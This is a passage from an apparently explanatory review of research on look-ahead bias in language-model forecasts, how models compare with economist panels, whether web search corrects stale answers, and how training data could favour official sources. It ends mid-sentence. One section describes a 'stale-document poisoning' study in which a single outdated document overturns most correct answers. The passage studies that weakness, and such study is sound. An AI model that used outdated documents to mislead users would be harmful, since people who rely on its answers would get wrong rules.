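Economists often test a forecasting method by applying it to the past. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) gave models the characteristics of real forecasters and the data available at the time. The simulated forecasts resembled the human ones and were often more accurate. Such a result is hard to interpret if the model was trained on text describing what happened next. The forecasts may then reflect look-ahead bias, which is the error of letting later information affect an answer that should use only what people knew at the time.

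High accuracy alone doesn't prove look-ahead bias, since a model might simply forecast well. Crane and colleagues therefore looked at errors of recall. They asked for the first release of GDP growth in a quarter and told the model to use no data from later quarters. Then they calculated

$$\varepsilon_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \omega_{t+1} = y_{t+1} - f_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the model's error for quarter $t$. The surprise $\omega_{t+1}$ is the difference between growth in the next quarter and $f_t$, professional forecasters' median forecast for that quarter. In quarter $t$, nobody could have known the surprise, so it should be unrelated to the error.

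In the simplest comparison, the model's answer for the current quarter was unrelated to surprise growth in the next. A link appeared once the researchers controlled for current growth, recent growth and the forecast. For 1990–2024, excluding 2020, each point of surprise growth in the next quarter was associated with an answer about 0.16 points higher for the current one. The link was stronger for 1960–1989 but absent when they analysed the whole period together. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. It also depends on the assumption that forecasters used the available information well, which they don't always do.

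The model also made mistakes about when agencies had released their figures. Crane and colleagues told it to assume it was 5 p.m. on a day in 2014 or early 2015 and asked for the latest month covered by each of 13 indicators. On 20.2% of days, more than half of its replies about at least one indicator named a month whose data the agency had not yet released. In early January 2015, for example, it treated the December unemployment rate as public, although the release came unusually late, on 9 January. The model overlooked new releases even more often. Telling it to be less cautious improved its answers about construction spending, but for inflation the change mostly replaced out-of-date answers with premature ones.

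A simpler test is to check whether a model uses words coined after the text it was given. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a model transcripts of calls in which companies discussed their results with investors between September and November 2019, and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the outputs, though it was coined months after the calls. Other leaks of later information are harder to spot. When given a call by the video company Zoom, Llama 2 also mentioned the shift to remote work, which an analyst could have predicted in 2019 but which became much more prominent in 2020.

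Sarkar and Vafa also gave a model biographies of candidates in US House elections decided by margins of 0.5% to 2%. It picked the winner 70–80% of the time, though researchers usually treat such close races as unpredictable. Future information still leaked into the model's risk predictions even when it was told not to use any. Hiding company names might not prevent this either, since a model could still identify 70% of the firms from parts of their calls.

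### Instructions to forget

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) give stronger evidence in *The Memorization Problem* that instructions can fail. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before that date and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time. The 40% is rough because few such quarters existed when they ran the test, but the contrast is too large to dismiss.

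Near-perfect accuracy is compatible with the weak recall of GDP that Crane and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and prompts, and it is easier to say whether growth was above 2.5% than to give the exact rate.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that lower accuracy would not have shown that the instruction worked. A model can produce worse forecasts on request while its weights still contain the outcome, so the same answers could come from real forecasting or suppressed recall. They conclude that only outcomes from after the cutoff can test forecasting skill. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) supports this with a test in which a model was given only a firm and a date, and its apparent knowledge of the result dropped sharply at the cutoff.

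The problem extends to judgements about old documents. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of an optimistic article about housing from 2007. A model trained only on text up to that year might label its tone "optimistic", while one also trained on later writing about the 2008 crash might label it "negative". This is perhaps the clearest way that later talk, and not just later data, could affect an answer about the past. The example is hypothetical, though, and the researchers didn't measure how much of the effect would come from commentary.

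### Changing only the date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing the right forecast. They gave a model three statistics, the date and an instruction to ignore everything after an earlier date. Then they gave it the same statistics and the same instruction but moved the date to 2030. One pair of prompts worked like this:

1. The first prompt gave the date as May 2005, with an interest rate of 3.0%, GDP growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. It told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002 and asked for the interest rate a year later.
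2. The second prompt gave the date as February 2030, with the same three statistics and the same limit of May 2002. It also asked for the interest rate a year later.
3. The researchers collected 100 forecasts from each prompt. A model that obeyed the limit should produce the same spread of forecasts for both, because it would know equally little about 2005 and 2030.

They repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 and for forecasts of interest rates, inflation and GDP growth. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, all leading open models in 2025, failed on all three indicators. The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

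In November 2008, the interest rate was 1%, growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. With the true date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession and made low forecasts. With the date changed to 2030, they emphasized inflation more and forecast higher values. For May 2021, they forecast faster growth with the true date because they interpreted the figures as part of the recovery from COVID-19, even though the prompt barred them from using anything after May 2018.

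Most of this leaked information came from after the limit but was already public on the stated date. The instruction was also odd, because it set "today" in 2021 but ruled out knowledge from the previous three years. A model might have treated the stated date as the real limit. When Eliseev and Seleznev moved the limit to the stated date, the models still failed. That version is less conclusive, because a model may legitimately have information about the background to 2021 but can't have any about the background to 2030. At least one reply clearly included information from after its stated date. In a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

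A model might also react to the year itself, regardless of what it knows about that year. To check this, the researchers compared forecasts for different future years. These also differed, but usually by much less than the forecasts for true and false dates.

### What the memory is worth

A model can also appear to have a memory that it lacks. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only the name of a quarter and asked whether US growth had been above 2%. They scored the answers by

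$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{strong}} > s_{\text{weak}})$$

which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen quarter of strong growth a higher score than a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing should give 0.5. Yet a model trained only on text from before 2012 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have known about. Its existing associations with dates happened to match the outcomes.

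Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared seven ordinary open models, all with weights released by 2024, with a set of date-limited models that scored 0.48. The ordinary models scored 0.66–0.83, and for six of them the advantage was unlikely to be due to chance. They seemed to have memorized which years had strong growth. When the researchers compared quarters within the same year, the scores fell to 0.53–0.62, too close to guessing to show that the models had memorized single quarters.

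This memory made no detectable difference to estimates of current growth. The researchers had the language models read statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and added the results to a statistical model. When the language models could know the outcomes, the statistical model's error was between 0.9% higher and 3.4% lower. But the test could reliably detect only improvements of at least about 9–13%, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit. Tests on share prices have many more outcomes to work with. In those tests, *DatedGPT* (2026) found that most models did better when their training text covered the period they were predicting.

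Arunkumar and colleagues also searched the main training corpus of OLMo 2 for distinctive 14-word passages from the Federal Reserve's documents. Among documents released up to 2022, they found passages from 183 of 189 statements but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes. The same committee issues both, so authority can't explain the difference. The press quotes the short statements heavily, and a passage counts as found even if it appears only in a quotation. News coverage may therefore help determine which official texts a model learns from, even when the coverage doesn't contradict them.

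The safest way to avoid look-ahead bias is to ask a model for a figure that nobody has published yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) did this for 16 US indicators and compared the models' estimates with those of economists at the Federal Reserve and in a Bloomberg survey. A model with current information might repeat the economists' published estimates, but three tests found no evidence of copying.

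Nobody seems to have repeated Crane and colleagues' recall test on a model released in 2026. A newer model may blend first and revised figures less because it recalls each more exactly. But it would then also remember later outcomes better, so look-ahead bias won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

### Models and panels of economists

No official body certifies economists' shared opinion the way one certifies a statistic. The closest thing to an official record is a series of polls by the Clark Center in Chicago (formerly the IGM panel), in which leading academic economists say how far they agree with statements about policy. Each poll records the panel's answers on a given date, though the majority could still be wrong.

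In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) tested 15 models without search on 885 of these statements, dating from 2011 to 2026. For each statement, each model chose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the researchers compared its choice with the panel's most common answer.

| | Same answer | Same answer or one step away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% |
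| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% |

A match rate of around 60% is relatively high, because the economists' own answers matched their panel's most common answer only 52.4% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models did better than that. The models also almost never chose "strongly agree", which made up 13.1% of the economists' responses, so they sometimes missed a match only because they agreed less strongly. The second column overstates how well the models matched the panel, because "uncertain" is one step away from both "agree" and "disagree".

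The models matched the panel less often on statements from after 2019, but the year of a poll only weakly predicted their errors. The average error grew by 0.007 steps a year, or less than a tenth of a step over a decade. When Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and how uncertain the economists were, the yearly increase fell to 0.002 steps and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They conclude that models do badly on contested questions, and that recent questions are contested more often.

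That conclusion is plausible, but part of the pattern comes from the scoring. If 40% of economists choose "agree" and 35% choose "uncertain", a model that picks "uncertain" counts as wrong, although its answer is nearly as common among the experts. The year of a poll also dates only the topic, and the commentary a model was trained on may be older or newer. A model could have learned its answer to a 2012 statement from academic papers of the 1990s or blog posts from 2024.

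*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) counts a claim about cause and effect as contested only if people expect different effects because they disagree about markets and government intervention. By that standard, tariffs could dominate the news for a year without the claim that a particular tariff raises prices becoming contested. Claims that are heatedly argued in public but uncontested in this sense would be the most useful for testing whether models follow commentary, because disagreement among experts couldn't explain why a model moved away from their view.

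Gürdal and Torul did find signs that prominence matters. On the same statement, 13 of the 15 models were more likely to match a Nobel laureate than an ordinary panel member, by 0.7–3.0 percentage points across the models. Laureates have more authority, but newspapers also quote them more often, so it's unclear whether authority or repetition explains the difference. The models also matched American economists more closely than European ones, as one would expect if their training text included a lot of American commentary.

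The models also agreed with each other far more than economists do. Two models gave the same answer to 69.4% of the statements, compared with 39.1% for two economists. Even on the most contested third of the statements, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Similar training text or similar fine-tuning could produce this uniformity. Agreement among several chatbots about a disputed policy is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among several economists.

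The evidence is mixed on which economists the models' answers resemble. Ten of the 15 models gave answers closer to those of market-oriented economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution than to those of economists from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. But when the researchers analysed the wording of the models' reasons on 346 disputed statements, 14 of the 15 were closer to a simulated version of MIT's Daron Acemoglu than to a simulated version of Hoover's John Cochrane. Claude wrote the simulated economists' answers, so the second comparison reflects Claude's picture of the two men as much as their views.

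### Households, the press and an untested claim

Other researchers have compared models with the public. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, had GPT answer survey questions as households with different incomes and backgrounds. Its answers reproduced several patterns in real households' views of inflation, including a strong reaction to food prices, but did not follow a consistent account of how consumer prices rise. Rillo (2025), in *Representative Agents in Disguise*, also gave models local news and compared the expectations they generated with a survey of American consumers. Despite strict date limits, the models occasionally referred to later events.

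A model can imitate a worried shopper without adopting the shopper's view, and it might still give the official inflation rate when asked directly. The tests on economists have the same limitation, because Gürdal and Torul began every prompt by telling the model it was an expert academic economist. People who ask a chatbot about rent control don't usually do that. If models have learned both the experts' view and the popular one, as the persona theory of truthfulness would suggest, which one they give could depend on how the question is worded.

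None of these studies compares models' answers with press coverage of tariffs, rent control, inflation or minimum wages. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) offers some material for such a test, because it lists popular economic misconceptions alongside opposing statements. Two of the misconceptions are that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Both are much older than the web, so a model that endorsed them could be repeating an old belief rather than recent commentary.

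A direct test would instead need a policy whose effects economists have long agreed on, but where much recent commentary contradicts that consensus. Researchers should ask the models separately what the policy does and what most experts think it does, as with medical guidelines, and should not tell the models to answer as economists.

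## Does access to search correct the problem?

Search often corrects outdated answers, because models nearly always follow a current document when given one. But they also follow many outdated documents, even when they had the right answer from memory, and they can seldom tell from dates alone whether a rule still applies. There is less evidence on whether search leads chatbots to repeat popular falsehoods. In small tests, chatbots mostly avoided false claims about public policy, though they accepted some fake images and videos as real.

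### From question to answer

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot with web search for the maximum deposit. A typical system works in four steps, and a preference for new pages can enter at each one:

1. The model writes a search query. If it adds "2026" or "latest", pages that mention this year gain an advantage over a statute from 2004.
2. A search engine returns candidate pages. Search engines often reward pages that look freshly updated, even if the update only fixed a typo.
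3. A model reranks the candidates by how relevant they seem. A recent date may move a page up the list.
4. The model writes an answer from the top few pages, choosing which of them to believe and cite.

AI systems cite newer pages than an ordinary search engine returns. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Google and three AI systems 200 questions asking for product rankings, 100 about electronics and 100 about cars. The table shows the median age of the pages.

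| System | Electronics | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 148 days |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 162 days |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 217 days |
| Google | 130 days | 493 days |

The researchers could date fewer than half of Google's pages about cars, so that gap is uncertain. Newer pages are also usually better for shopping advice. In a separate set of electronics questions, the AI systems drew less on community and social media pages than Google did. These pages made up 34% of Google's results, but 8% of GPT-4o's sources and 1% of Claude's. The recent commentary that search brings into an answer is mostly journalism, reviews and company pages.

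Systems also cite newer pages for time-sensitive questions. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that, among cited pages with a date, 61% of those cited for time-sensitive questions were less than about a month old, compared with 32% for all questions. A page's age had almost no relation to where in the answer the system cited it. Any preference for new pages therefore seems to affect which sources systems select, not how they arrange them.

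### Dates that change a ranking

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the reranking step on its own. Seven models each ranked 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. The researchers then added an invented publication date to every passage, leaving the text unchanged. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, the one above it got the same day in 2024, and so on back to 1926 for the passage in first place. The models then ranked the passages again.

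The researchers measured how much newer the top ten became:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(y_i^{\text{after}} - y_i^{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the invented year of the passage at position $i$. In another test, four open models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, and had the models choose again.

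| Model | Shift, 2021 queries | Shift, 2022 queries | Choices reversed between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.91 years | 4.78 years | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.24 years | 2.97 years | Not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.80 years | 2.18 years | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.05 years | 2.79 years | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1.32 years | 1.86 years | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 years | 1.40 years | Not tested |
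| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.82 years | 1.46 years | 9% |

Individual passages moved by as many as 95 places, but the average effect was modest. Sorting only by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer. A shift of 4.8 years would result from one passage jumping from 58th place to tenth.

Some of the shift may have nothing to do with dates. The passages ranked highest at first had the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would make the top ten newer, even if the model ignored the dates. Fang and colleagues don't report a second ranking without dates, which would show how much the order changes anyway. Smaller models may look more biased partly because their rankings are less stable. The test on pairs is better evidence, although adding any text might reverse some close choices.

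All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the ranking test on models from 2026. The closest test of newer models concerns the last step, writing the answer. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026), Oh, Jwa and colleagues gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the time of its last edit and a crawl date. One question asked which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The older version named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one, from 8 July, named the Boston Bruins.

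The researchers gave one version a crawl date of 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the dates. The swap should make no difference, because crawling an old page again doesn't update it. But when the older version had the crawl date that matched the question, accuracy fell by 37.6–51.4 percentage points in five open models. Telling the models not to choose by crawl date didn't remove the effect.

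Accuracy also fell by 29.0–39.6 points when the two crawl dates were 15 and 16 July and the older version had the later one, so a simple preference for the earlier date can't explain the drop. Swapping two distant dates had much less effect, which suggests that the models treated a date close to the one in the question as a sign that the text applied. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects, so the best current models may have largely overcome this weakness.

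Models don't favour new text in every task. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that the papers GPT-5.1 cited to draw a contrast were on average 2.8 years older than those human researchers chose.

### When an old document overturns a right answer

Search can cause staleness as well as correct it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of official rules or advice in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. In one, the US Supreme Court ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies in 2024. The researchers asked each question without documents, then gave the model one outdated document and calculated

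$$P = \frac{\text{correct answers that became wrong}}{\text{answers that were correct without a document}}$$

One outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers, or 89%. Among four open models, the share ranged from 17% to 91%. Llama 3.1 70B had both the lowest share, on software, and the highest, on medicine.

Models in the main test were instructed to follow the document if it conflicted with their own knowledge. In a comparison using a neutral label for the document, this instruction raised the share of medical answers overturned from 37% to 75% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 30% to 66% in Llama 3.1 8B. Real searches also usually return several pages, some of which may give the current rule. The main test therefore probably overstates how often search overturns a correct answer, though the rates were high even without the instruction.

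When the researchers supplied the current document instead, the open models they tested gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. The benefit of search therefore depends heavily on which version of a document the system finds, as it did with the German retrieval system that filtered statutes by date.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can tell when a document stops applying. For 50 of the reversals, they showed models the same old document and asked about two dates, one while it was valid and one after its replacement. They calculated

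$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{replaced}}$$

where $R$ is the share of answers that follow the old document. A model that always judged correctly would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | Told in a sentence when the document stopped applying | Told in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
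| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the first column are partly reasonable. A rule from 2004 may still be in force in 2026, as the imaginary Tenancy Act is, so a document's age doesn't show whether anything has replaced it. With dates alone, a model has to recall the replacement. Given the date the old rule ended, it only has to compare two dates, and the larger models did this almost perfectly.

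### When newer is better

Ranking newer documents higher would reduce outdated answers after a real change in the deposit cap, but it would also favour the new cap for a lease signed in 2023. If parliament had not changed the cap, it would rank this year's posts about the rumour above the government's copy of the Act.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker that combines relevance with date. It reduced the share of overturned answers in medicine and law by 4.6–10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The reduction was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour outdated documents. Each set of results contained one current document and two outdated ones, so the newest was always right. The test therefore doesn't show how often preferring new pages would cause errors when an older page is right.

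*Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* describes a more careful rule that gives preference to documents dated closest to the time in question but not after it. This would help with the 2023 lease but not with the rumour, because a post from last week is closer to today than a statute from 2004. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) cautions that sorting by date can make results less relevant, and that a model told to favour recent statements can still pick the wrong value.

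None of these experiments gives a model both an unchanged official rule and newer commentary that contradicts it. That would be the most useful test of whether search makes the problem worse, especially since models are also sensitive to repetition among the documents they read.

### Checking whether a document is still current

Some systems use another model, called an LLM judge, to check an answer before the user sees it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether four judges detect that an answer cites a document that has been replaced. They used 48 pairs of internet standards because the publisher keeps an exact record of which standard replaced which. They gave the judges the title, date and abstract of both documents, but removed any sentence announcing the replacement.

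When the researchers also supplied the relevant line from the publisher's record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning |
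|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The incomplete record caused every judge to miss replacements that it could otherwise detect from the documents. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't fix this. Warning that the record might omit replacements helped three judges a great deal, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

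The judges rarely objected to a document just because it was old. When an answer cited a replaced standard but the question concerned a date before the replacement, they wrongly objected in at most 3 of 48 cases with no record. Their main weakness was accepting official-looking records too readily, much like the models that accepted altered European Union laws.

Internet standards are a fairly easy case because a replacement often repeats the old document's title and much of its abstract. The judges did worse when the titles differed. The study also covered only whole documents, whereas a deposit reform might change one number in one section of a long Act.

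### False claims that circulate online

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on current discourse more directly. Over five months, it asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about fake content and false claims, before and after publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors. Some persisted after publication. For example, two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real.

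Most of the errors concerned images and videos, and spotting a fake picture is a different skill from knowing the law. At least one error seems to come from outdated information, since Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. Full Fact doesn't report the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors.

Full Fact's benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, addresses institutional facts more directly. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects that included voter ID and support for asylum seekers. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive subjects, but they sometimes gave outdated policies or figures as current, or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. With only 22 questions, the evidence is limited, but it suggests that chatbots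 give outdated information on such subjects more often than they repeat popular falsehoods.

Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. How a product uses the pages it finds may therefore matter as much as whether it can search.

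Results also depend on which pages the model is given. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which step-by-step reasoning and web search were not enough. Supplying summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, raised the F1 score from 0.27 to 0.90 in the best case. The summaries help only with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. For the deposit cap, someone would first have to write an article explaining that it is still two months.

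## Can training give reliable sources more weight?

Developers already give more weight in training to text they consider good. Doing this for reliable sources would help when commentary contradicts an unchanged rule, but not when a model's knowledge is out of date. Choosing the sources is harder than weighting them, because the filters developers use to find "quality" pages mostly select for a clear, educational style, regardless of who published the page.

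### What extra weight does to the count

In the earlier deposit example, 6,000 documents gave the correct cap of two months and 9,000 gave one month, so a frequency-matching model put 40% probability on the correct cap. Suppose 2,000 of the 6,000 are institutional documents, such as copies of the Act and official guidance, and none of the 9,000 are. If the developer counts each institutional document three times, the correct cap has 10,000 documents against 9,000, and the model puts 52.6% on it.

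In general, suppose $a$ documents support the correct answer and $b$ support the wrong one, with institutional shares $s$ and $t$. If each institutional document counts $k$ times, then

$$p = \frac{a\,[1+s(k-1)]}{a\,[1+s(k-1)] + b\,[1+t(k-1)]}$$

If parliament really did cut the cap, there are official documents for the old rule as well as the new one. When $s$ and $t$ are equal, the brackets cancel and the weighting has no effect.

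| What parliament did | Correct answer, unweighted | Correct answer, institutions counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,000 of 15,000 (40%) | 10,000 of 19,000 (52.6%) |
| Cut the cap to one month | 1,500 of 7,500 (20%) | 2,500 of 12,500 (20%) |

Source weighting therefore addresses commentary but not outdated information. Even if the developer deleted all 2,000 old official documents and tripled the new ones, only 2,500 of the resulting 6,500 documents, or 38%, would be about the new cap. The other 4,000, which were accurate when written, would still be about the old one.

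### Repeating chosen text

Some pages already get extra weight by accident. FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, was deduplicated within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page captured every time could appear up to 96 times. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that removing duplicates across all crawls worked badly. In one old crawl, the 10% of text kept was worse than the 90% removed. Keeping the copies probably favours durable pages such as statute databases, but it also multiplies outdated pages that nobody takes down.

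In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how much deliberate repetition helps by training models on web text plus one specialised collection, shown one to seven times. Models predicted new text of the same kind best after seeing the collection 5–6 times for mathematics, 4–5 times for code, and 3–4 times for Wikipedia or medical text.

Repeating text helps less than adding new text, though. When the researchers kept Wikipedia's share of training fixed but repeated a smaller set of articles, predictions became much worse once each article was shown more than twice. Three copies of the Act probably add less than three different official documents about the cap, so the 52.6% may be too high.

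Heavy repetition also harms the rest of the model. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) filled 10% of the training text with exact copies and varied how many times each document appeared. For a model with 344 million weights, roughly 100–155 appearances did the most harm. At that level, the model did no better than one trained without repeats using two-thirds of the computing power. Showing official text three times is far below this range, but the most harmful number fell as models grew, and the experiment didn't include models of commercial size.

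### What quality filters select

Before repeating good text, a developer has to find it among billions of pages. For FineWeb-Edu, the developers had Llama 3 70B rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3. This reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Training a model on the filtered pages instead of all of FineWeb raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions.

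The developers had told Llama to judge whether a page would be useful for teaching in primary and grade school. Pages earned points for coherence, a clear style and relevance to the curriculum, and could get a top score only if they had no complex content. The criteria did not include accuracy or authorship. A statute would probably score badly, and the filter did reduce the share of text about business, finance and law.

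Newer filters also select for educational value. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the FineWeb-Edu instructions almost unchanged, and *Edu-QuRating* (2026) splits the score into six educational dimensions.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a filter trained to distinguish good examples from random web pages. The good examples were instructions with model answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Models trained on the tenth of pages the filter ranked highest scored 41.0 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia.

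The researchers also tried PageRank, which rates a page by the links leading to it and is their closest measure of authority. In a smaller test, keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank lowered the benchmark score from 27.5 to 26.1. The benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, so PageRank could still be good for finding pages that state the law. But developers who choose filters by benchmark scores have little reason to select for authority.

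Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how far the scores depend on style by having an AI model rewrite 100,000 web pages to read like Wikipedia while keeping the same facts. Average scores rose on all three filters they tested, and roughly 5–7% of the pages passed only after being rewritten. For example, the score for one person's notes on a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76.

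A polished article that presents the deposit rumour as law could therefore pass a filter that rejects the Act. If a third of the 9,000 mistaken documents were polished enough to count three times, $t$ would equal $s$ and the correct cap would fall back to 40%.

Using statutes as the good examples might not solve this. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal filter of the DCLM type gives a page $x$ the score

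$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities show how common such a page is among the good examples and on the web. A kind of page that makes up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web scores 0.91. A kind that makes up 20% of both scores only 0.5, although it is far more typical of the good examples. The filter mainly removes what looks like ordinary web text. With strict filtering, some models even became worse at predicting the good examples themselves. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that this kind of "quality" is closer to similarity of style or subject.

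Filters can still help some institutional text. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better than those trained on FineWeb. *Data, Data Everywhere* used a different filter and found that law was among the subjects with the largest proportion of high-quality pages. But no filter described here checks whether a page comes from the body responsible for the rule it describes.

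### Choosing the mixture

Developers also decide what share of training each kind of text gets. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI trained many tiny models on different mixtures of text and used their benchmark results to predict the best mixture for the full model. The chosen mixture greatly increased the share of text about science and software.

Within each topic, the developers then repeated the pages with the highest quality scores. In their example, they dropped the bottom 40% and used the top 5% seven times. If the official documents in the deposit example were given a weight of seven, the correct cap would reach 66.7%. It would overtake the rumour at a weight of 2.5. But the quality scores came from a filter modelled on DCLM's, with chatbot conversations added to the good examples, so a page didn't score higher for being official.

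A chosen source can also be out of date. Olmo 3's academic PDFs ran to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023.

Extra weight may have almost no effect until it passes a threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographical facts when the biographies made up 30% or less of its training text, but about 80% when the share was 40%. At 20%, it recalled almost none even after seeing each biography about 200 times.

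Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall loss most by learning common patterns of web text, and it stores the biographies only once they appear often enough to be worth the capacity. This threshold is lower for larger models. It probably matters less for a famous Act, which many other pages quote, than for an obscure regulation that appears on one official site. Training on a random part of the collection helped, because each remaining fact came up more often, and so did adding compact restatements of the facts.

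### A curated late stage

Official text might have more effect if it is used late in pretraining. The shift in the year OLMo 2 treated as current suggested that late text has more influence than expected from its volume. Olmo 3's second stage uses 100 billion tokens, of which about 27% are selected web pages, 20% code, 19% mathematics and 5% academic PDFs. Questions and answers made from Reddit posts make up 5.9%, nearly twice the share of those made from Wikipedia. The list of data sources has no separate category for statutes, clinical guidelines or official statistics.

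The developers also describe a way to test a new source with little compute. They continue training a model on 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion from the web, then compare it with a model that got 10 billion from the web. The same test could be used on a collection of statutes and guidelines, with questions about unchanged rules that people commonly get wrong.

Repeating text needs more care towards the end of training, when developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. Li and colleagues found that reducing it earlier made repeated text harmful after fewer showings, possibly because the model then fits the exact wording more closely.

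### Labelling documents with their source

Repetition and filtering change how much text a model sees, but labels tell it where the text came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the website before each document for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. In the first phase, training reduces

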